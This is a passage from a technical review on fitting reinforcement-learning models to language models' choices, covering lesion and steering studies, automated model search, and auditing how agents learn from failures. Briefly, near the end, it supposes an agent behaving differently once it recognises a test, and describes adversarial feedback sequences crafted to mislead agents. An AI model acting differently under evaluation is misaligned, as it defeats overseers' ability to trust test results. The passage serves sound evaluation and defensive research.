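| learning only from immediate rewards | 2,864 |
| repeating frequent past choices | 5,745 |

Q-learning fit Llama's choices significantly better than a model that learns from immediate rewards (p = 0.001), but it left much unexplained. Llama made 4,600 choices after the random episodes, for which guessing would give a negative log-likelihood of 3,188. If the fit covers those choices, Q-learning gave each one a typical probability of only 0.55. The repetition model scored far worse than guessing, even though a freely fitted repetition weight could have matched guessing at zero. Its result is therefore uninformative and doesn't rule out a habit of repetition alongside learning. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding such a habit to the learning model.

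A feature in block 34 had the strongest correlation with the error, at 0.58. The feature jumped when rewards or transitions changed partway through a run. Since it was the best match from 80 blocks, some of the correlation is due to selection.

To test whether the error feature mattered, the team set it to zero (lesioned it) before every choice. Llama then earned significantly less, and its choices looked less like a Q-learner's. Lesioning a different feature in the same block, the one least related to the error, did not make the choices look less like a Q-learner's. Multiplying the error feature by −10 weakened the correlations of later features with both values and errors.

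The lesion is good evidence that the feature contributed to the choices, but weaker evidence that it served as a prediction error. The researchers intervened at the word just before Llama named its choice, so they may have disrupted choosing rather than learning. The control is also weak if the least related feature was barely active. A stronger control would remove a feature of similar strength that carries other information.

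### Grids and graphs

In the second task, Llama read the moves of 50 simulated Q-learners navigating a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was not just continuing a pattern of moves. Lesioning four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the learners' errors, made the predictions significantly worse, while control lesions barely changed them. But the moves came from Q-learners, and a network that predicts their moves well may represent their errors without learning the same way when it makes its own choices.

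A peer reviewer proposed the simpler explanation that Llama looks up the best past episode and repeats what happened there. This look-up model did about as well as Q-learning on the original grid. When Demircan and colleagues then used a seven-by-seven grid with random starting positions, the look-up model's predictions fell to around chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. This rules out copying from the best episode, but not rereading all episodes and weighting them.

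The third task had no rewards. Llama read 401 words generated by a random walk through a network of 15 words in three clusters, and predicted each next word. The successor representation describes such a network by how often a learner expects to visit each word in the future, with later visits counting less. It can be learned from temporal-difference errors. Llama's features matched this representation (maximum correlation 0.62) better than they matched a table of transition probabilities (0.49). Lesioning the feature most related to the temporal-difference error reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, against a ceiling of 25%.

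The representation doesn't settle how Llama arrived at it. If T is the table of transition probabilities and I the identity matrix, the successor representation M is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

A player that only counts transitions can therefore calculate it from the table without using temporal-difference errors. The error signals are better evidence. Llama's features had a maximum correlation of 0.60 with the temporal-difference errors, but only 0.18 with a measure of how surprising each transition was given the counts.

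In the two-step game, the appendix reports, the simulated learner averaged the error over the last four transitions, a number the researchers chose because it fitted both the choices and the activations well. In the other tasks it averaged over the whole history, which the researchers justify by a transformer's ability to combine information from many past episodes. A learner that rereads the whole record at each step differs from one that corrects a value once and discards the outcome. Llama's features may therefore reflect a summary of how recent outcomes differed from expectations, rather than a single correction.

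The team repeated most analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both played the two-step game worse than Llama, and the learning models predicted their choices less accurately, but the correlations between features and errors were similar. The signals are therefore not unique to Llama. The result also suggests that a model can contain an error-like signal without using it well.

### Signals that a network carries but doesn't use

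*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of "dopamine neurons" that encode reward prediction errors while a model solves a problem. The researchers measured expected success at each paragraph of an answer by having the model complete the answer many times from that point and averaging the results. They then trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations, to predict unexpected changes in this expectation. The rewards came from solving the problem rather than from a list of past payouts, so the result doesn't show that similar neurons guide choices in a bandit task.

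A probe can also find a signal that has no effect on behaviour. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studied how examples in a prompt change the sentence structures that language models prefer. It used steering vectors, sets of numbers added to a network's activations to change its output. Editing the part of a vector that represented a verb's usual structure changed the model's preferences as predicted. The vectors also contained error signals that could have driven the learning, but the network did not use them to produce its output. The same could be true of an error signal in a bandit task, or of the activations in Gemma-7B that correlate with relative value.

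The fitted inverse temperature raises a similar problem, since a network might represent how variable its output will be without that representation controlling the output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) located an internal representation of entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Steering this representation across a range of 0.93 units changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 units in a chat and 0.06 in ordinary text. If the representation had controlled the output, the two changes would have been about equal. Steering a representation of surprise did change the entropy by roughly the expected amount.

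*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found much the same for commitment to an action. A readout of the activations predicted how strongly an agent favoured one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But steering towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than steering in a random direction. The paper warns against concluding that the representation has no causal role. The interventions covered only some layers and directions, and their failure is hard to interpret because no steering direction was known to work in that model.

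### What would count as evidence of a mechanism

A fit would become evidence about the language model's algorithm if researchers found the fitted model's variables inside the network and changing those variables altered its choices as predicted. The result would also have to hold on a task the researchers had not used to find the variables.

To show that a feature represents value, researchers need histories that separate value from recent rewards and the coming choice, because the three usually rise and fall together and a feature that represents one will correlate with the others. For example, two lists of outcomes can give machine A the same learned value even though one ends in a win and the other in a loss. A feature that represents value should be about equal after both lists, while one that represents the last reward should differ. Even a feature that passes this test would not distinguish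 updating from rereading, because a player that rereads the list also arrives at an estimate before it chooses.

The prediction error is more useful for that purpose, since rereading doesn't require one. The delta rule also predicts how large the effect of changing it should be. Suppose both machines start at 0.5, α is 0.3, β is 5, and machine A has just won for the first time:

| Change to the error signal | New value of A | Probability of choosing A again |
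|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| doubled | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| set to zero | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| reversed | 0.35 | 0.32 |

A drop in performance after a lesion is consistent with the third row, but almost any damage to the network could also cause one. If doubling the signal raised the fitted learning rate and reversing it made the model avoid winning machines, damage would be a much less likely explanation. Demircan and colleagues did not report learning rates fitted after their interventions. Others could estimate them using the same prompts and an open-weight model.

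A more direct test of rereading would block every token after the list from attending to any line in it except the latest one for each machine. Suppose machine A has won five times and then lost, and B is untried. If the network has stored a running value at A's latest line, that value is 0.64, and the model should still choose A with a probability of 0.67. If it gathers the rewards only when it reaches the question, it can now use only the loss, so A's estimate falls to 0.35 and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.32. Blocking an equal number of irrelevant lines instead would show how much of the change comes from the blocking itself.

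*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) shows how such controls work in a model trained to play a board game. The researchers ran the model on one board, replaced some of its activations with those from another, and checked which board's best move it made. Activations from a random, unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases. Without any replacement, the model made the other board's best move in 10 of 100 paired cases. The researchers conclude that the effect of the paired boards came from the activations' content rather than from general disruption. A bandit version of this test could transfer activations between two histories that favour different machines.

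The same intervention can have a different effect in a different context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that steering that pushed a model towards treating questions as factual in an empty prompt pushed it the opposite way after a conversation about chakras. Researchers should therefore find an error signal in one task and test it, unchanged, in another with different wording and payouts. The autoencoders trained on Llama could not pass this test because each was specific to its task, as Demircan and colleagues acknowledge. The fitted learning rate may differ between the two tasks, but the signal should play the same role in both.

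A behavioural model can also predict the effects of steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses one account of changing beliefs for both examples in a prompt and changes to activations. In a bandit task, the softmax rule already links the two. With β at 5, raising A's value by 0.1 should add 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing A, whether the increase comes from steering or from a change in the list of outcomes. If steering and outcomes were interchangeable in this way across many histories, the fitted value would describe something inside the network as well as its choices.

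### Searching for models automatically

Most fits in earlier sections compare a few equations that researchers chose beforehand, usually from work on people. A language model may behave in a way that none of these equations describes, so automated search generates and tests many candidates.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The programs had to predict moves in rock-paper-scissors and were scored on their accuracy on held-out data and the simplicity of their code. The human data came from 411 people playing 300-round games against 15 kinds of bot, all of which a player could exploit by tracking their patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B each made 90,000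 choices under matching conditions.

The discovered programs predicted behaviour better than the standard models. The programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned values and tracked the opponent, but Gemini's program tracked the opponent in more detail and also learned from what other moves would have earned. The frontier language models also won more often than people. The researchers, who disclose that they all worked at Google during the study, note that the programs "may not correspond to actual causal mechanisms of behavior".

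The template for these programs also limits what the search can show about rereading. On each round, a program receives the latest moves and reward, along with a state it saved earlier, and returns a new state and a prediction. This form suits a learner that updates a stored value. A program could save the entire history in its state, but the simplicity score would penalize this. Finding an updating program is therefore no evidence that the language model updates a stored value. A template that supplied the whole history would make rereading easier to express, but updating and rereading programs would still make the same predictions wherever they are mathematically equivalent, and only the simplicity score would separate them.

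Search can also select programs that score well because of errors in the scoring. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a system called DisCo that checks each candidate before fitting it and rejects programs that use future outcomes or copy the choice they are supposed to predict. DisCo also removes parameters that are too strongly correlated with each other or vary too little between people.

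They tested DisCo on human data, including the two-step task and a task in which the best of three options changed every 15 trials. The table gives the average BIC for new participants, where lower is better:

| Task | Best standard model | Search from an empty model | Search from a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-step task | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.2 |
| changing best option | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |

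The search beat the standard models in both tasks, but the two-step comparison used simplified versions of them, so some of the gain there may come from components that the full versions already have. Starting from a familiar model helped the search in the two-step task but hindered it in the other. Automated search widens the set of hypotheses, but the language model that proposes the programs has learned from the published literature, so its candidates are likely to resemble existing theories.

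Researchers can also take candidate algorithms from inside a network. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped the features of small open-weight models into 270 functional units and suppressed or altered these units to test what they did. They then used patterns of activity during simulated decision tasks, including the two-step task, to suggest changes to standard cognitive models. The revised models fitted held-out behaviour better. This shows that the activations were a useful source of ideas. To show that a language model uses the revised algorithm, researchers would still have to alter the relevant units during the task and compare the change in its choices with what the new equations predict.

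## Using fitted parameters to audit how agents learn from feedback

A fit can be useful even if it doesn't identify the algorithm. An agent is a language model that takes many actions in a row, such as calling tools or running code, and sees the result of each. When a search service fails twice, the agent has to decide whether to try it again or switch, much as a player does in a bandit task. An audit would look for four tendencies:

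| Tendency | What to count in the choices | Parameter that could show it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| discounting bad news | how often the agent switches after a failure | low learning rate for losses, α⁻ | a habit of repeating choices |
| persistence after conditions change | failures before the agent leaves the old option | low α⁻ or high repetition weight ρ | a belief that the failures are bad luck |
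| early commitment | runs that settle on one option within a few trials | high inverse temperature β | a preference for a position or label |
| reliance on recent outcomes | the effect of the last outcome compared with older ones | high learning rates | a memory that drops older results |

Memory deserves particular attention because developers decide how much of its history an agent sees. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave three recent language models 25 psychological tasks with five memory set-ups. In a task about learning risks from experience, agents that saw their full history made the best choice 10.9 percentage points more often than agents that saw only the last six records.

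A short memory can also change the fitted parameters. In a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, everything before an option's last six outcomes makes up 53% of the weight in its estimated value. Hiding the earlier outcomes from the agent would raise the fitted learning rate even if the language model stayed the same. The parameters therefore describe the whole agent, including its memory.

### Two agents with the same score

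Suppose two agents choose between services A and B. Both follow the delta rule, start each value at 0.5, pick the service with the higher value, and have a learning rate of 0.3 for successes. For failures, one has a learning rate of 0.3 and the other 0.03. Both start with A, which works 20 times in a row, so both have a perfect score and value A at almost 1. Then A breaks. The agent with the higher rate switches after two failures, when A's value has dropped to 0.49. The other switches after 23. The 20 successes contain no information about this difference because the learning rate for failures, α⁻, has no effect until a call fails.

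A test with random failures does contain that information, but the scores may still be equal. Take two simpler agents that always stay with a service after a success. One switches after half of its failures and the other after one failure in 20. One service works 80% of the time and the other 20%. If g is the share of calls to the better service and s is the probability of switching after a failure, moves away from that service and back to it balance when

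g × 0.2 × s = (1 − g) × 0.8 × s

The switching probability s cancels, so g is 0.8 for both agents. The difference appears only after the two services swap success rates:

| | Switches after half of failures | Switches after 1 failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| calls to the better service before the swap | 80% | 80% |
| successful calls before the swap | 68% | 68% |
| chance of using the newly better service on the 11th call after the swap | 80% | 44% |
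| total successes lost because of the swap | 0.7 | 7.2 |

In a test of 1,000 calls with one swap, the agents' totals would differ by about 6.5 successes, but chance alone would typically shift each total by 15 or more. Total reward can even rise when flexibility falls, as it did for the language models in the random version of Wang and colleagues' reversal task.

Total reward is also a poor measure of stable differences between people. In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, the average reward per run had a reliability of 0.10, compared with 0.53 for the fitted learning rate for losses.

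Counting switches after failures would distinguish these two agents, but fitting a model helps explain why they differ, which matters for choosing a remedy. For agents that learn little from losses, Wang and colleagues suggest prompts or training that make the agent explain what a loss implies about the current situation. For agents that lower their estimate of the unchosen option after every win, they suggest having the agent evaluate that option on each trial. They have not yet tested either remedy.

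### The audit step by step

1. Choose tasks in which the candidate explanations predict different choices. Long losing streaks, for example, help to separate weak learning from losses and a habit of repeating choices. The candidates should include repetition and position terms. In reversal tasks, they should also include an update of the unchosen option, which the best-fitting models in three human studies had in common, according to *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*.

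2. Fix the model version, sampling settings, prompt, memory, tools and handling of invalid answers. Wang and colleagues accessed DeepSeek-V3.2 under the name "deepseek-chat", which contains no version number, so someone repeating the study later might get a different model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also warns about caching, in which a service answers a repeated prompt with a stored response.

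3. Run parameter recovery before collecting any data. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, did this for the reversal task that Wang and colleagues later gave to language models. The fits recovered both learning rates well, but true and recovered values of κ, which scales the update of the unchosen option, correlated at 0.08 at most. The simulated learners resembled people, and a narrow spread of true values can lower a correlation. Even so, κ estimates from single runs of this task need their own recovery test before anyone interprets them.

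4. Let the agent make its own choices in many complete runs, clearing its memory between runs. Cao and colleagues compared this with replay, where the history contains choices generated by a network trained on human data. Depending on the memory set-up, the agents would have chosen differently on 43% to 53% of trials. The memory set-up that looked most human also changed in four of the eight combinations of task and language model.

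5. Fit the candidates, predict runs left out of the fit, and simulate complete runs. In a two-step task, Cao and colleagues' network rated the choices of GPT-5.6 Luna with full memory as more probable than those of real people. Yet the agent repeated its first-stage choice 95.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% when the network itself played.

6. Repeat the test with different wordings, labels and option orders, and fit each version separately. A difference between two agents is convincing only if it persists across these versions.

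7. When a new model version comes out, test it alongside the old one with the same prompts and random draws. If the old version no longer reproduces its earlier results, the service has changed in some other way, and comparisons with stored results are unsafe.

### Reliability over repeated runs

Psychologists expect a test to give similar results when they repeat it. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* gives 0.7 as the conventional minimum for reliability. Schaaf and colleagues tested 69 people twice on a bandit task and 47 on the reversal task, five weeks apart. They also simulated learners whose parameters never changed, to see how much reliability the method could detect. These are the results for their hierarchical fits with two learning rates:

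| Parameter | Bandit, people | Bandit, simulated | Reversal, people | Reversal, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inverse temperature | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| learning rate for gains | 0.22 | 0.62 | about 0.01 | 0.58 |
| learning rate for losses | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

None of the human values reaches 0.7. The simulated learners had much higher reliability, so limited data can't explain all of the instability. Separate maximum-likelihood fits of the same model were even less reliable on the bandit task, with no value above 0.16. The simple rate of switching after a loss had a reliability of 0.48 in the bandit task and 0.54 in the reversal task, so fitting a model did not produce a clearly more stable measure.

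Other tasks can give more reliable estimates. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, 47 people played a four-armed bandit task twice, and their learning rates had reliabilities of 0.60 for reward and 0.63 for punishment.

An auditor can run a language model far more often than a psychologist can test a person. If each agent completes n runs with one wording, the reliability of its average is

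reliability = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_w² + σ_r²/n)

Here σ_a is the spread of true values between agents, σ_r is the spread between runs of one agent, and σ_w is the spread of the shifts that wording causes in individual agents. Suppose the gap between an agent's two learning rates has a standard deviation of about 0.27 between runs, as it did in Claude v1.3, its true value has a standard deviation of 0.1 between agents, and wording has no effect. Reliability is then 0.12 with one run per agent, 0.7 with 18 runs, and 0.93 with 100 runs.

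Extra runs can't average out the effect of wording. If σ_w is also 0.1, reliability with a single wording can't exceed 0.5, however many runs the auditor collects. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, finds that reliability results for language models are mixed and depend on the prompt and test format, among other things. Auditors still need repeated runs at a sampling temperature of zero, because answers can vary even then.

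People also change with practice. In the go/no-go study, their fitted sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first session and a session three days later. A language model that starts each run with an empty history can't improve in this way, but an agent that keeps notes between jobs might. An audit of such an agent should include runs with and without its accumulated notes.

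### Agreement between tasks

If a learning rate is a general property of an agent, different tasks that measure it should rank agents in a similar order. But when Eckstein and colleagues gave people three tasks, learning rates and decision noise varied more between tasks than between people. Decision noise in one task predicted noise in another only when the two tasks were similar. The learning rate for good outcomes showed the same pattern, but more weakly. People with a higher learning rate for losses in one task tended, if anything, to have a lower one in another.

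Eckstein and colleagues also simulated learners with the same parameters in all three tasks. Every fitted parameter agreed across the tasks, so fitting errors alone don't explain the human results. A better explanation is that the tasks called for different behaviour. In one, a loss always meant the choice was wrong, so fast learning from losses helped. In another, even the correct choice often went unrewarded, so reacting strongly to every loss hurt performance.

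An audit should compare tasks with the same structure but different stories, such as unreliable suppliers and unreliable search tools, and include a task in which losses are more informative. A flexible agent should have similar learning rates in the matched tasks and a higher learning rate for losses when they are more informative. An agent with the same low rate in every task would be consistent but inflexible.

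*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) applies a similar test to risk-taking. It ranks six language models in three tasks, checks whether the ranking stays the same across tasks, and concludes that some of the models are consistent. This doesn't establish that learning rates are also consistent across tasks, because they are a different measure from risk attitudes.

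### Prediction outside the test

The most important question for an audit is whether the parameters predict what an agent does in real work. Coda-Forno and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this kind of validity was "yet to be shown" for language models. For people, they cited evidence that risk-taking in the balloon task correlates with self-reported risky behaviour in everyday life.

Newer studies have not closed the gap. Wang and colleagues tested their language models only on bandit and reversal tasks. Cao and colleagues studied interactive agents, which are closer to real use, but their tasks were still psychological experiments. They also compared the agents' whole patterns of choices with people's instead of fitting learning rates.

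Even in people, the links between fitted parameters and other measures can be weak. Kwon and colleagues ran their automated search for a model of a planning task five times and compared the resulting parameters with participants' age, IQ and symptom scores. One parameter correlated with IQ in all five searches, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.17, so they accounted for at most 3% of the variation. A correlation with obsessive-compulsive symptoms appeared in just one search.

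Asking the agent how it would behave is not a safe substitute for testing it. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can explain how players should take turns in a coordination game but fail to take turns when they play.

A direct test would need many agents. Researchers could estimate α⁻ for each agent in a reversal task, then give it a programming job in which a tool stops working partway through, and count the failed calls before it tries something else. With 20 agents, only a correlation of about 0.44 or more would be statistically significant. A true correlation of 0.16 would take about 300 agents to detect reliably, and versions of the same language model wouldn't count as fully independent. The fitted rate should also predict the failed calls better than a simple count of switches after losses; otherwise the extra modelling adds nothing. An agent that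 recognised the reversal task as a test might also behave differently in the programming job.

An auditor can also test a fitted model's predictions on feedback designed to mislead the agent. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for weaknesses in how language models decide in bandit and trust tasks, because standard evaluations often overlook whether a model can withstand manipulation. A fitted model could help find such weaknesses before an attacker does. The auditor would search in simulation for sequences of outcomes that lead the fitted learner into serious mistakes, then give those sequences to the real agent in a closed test environment. If the agent made the same mistakes, the fitted model would have predicted behaviour under conditions it was not fitted to. If it didn't, the auditor would know not to rely on the fitted parameters under those conditions.
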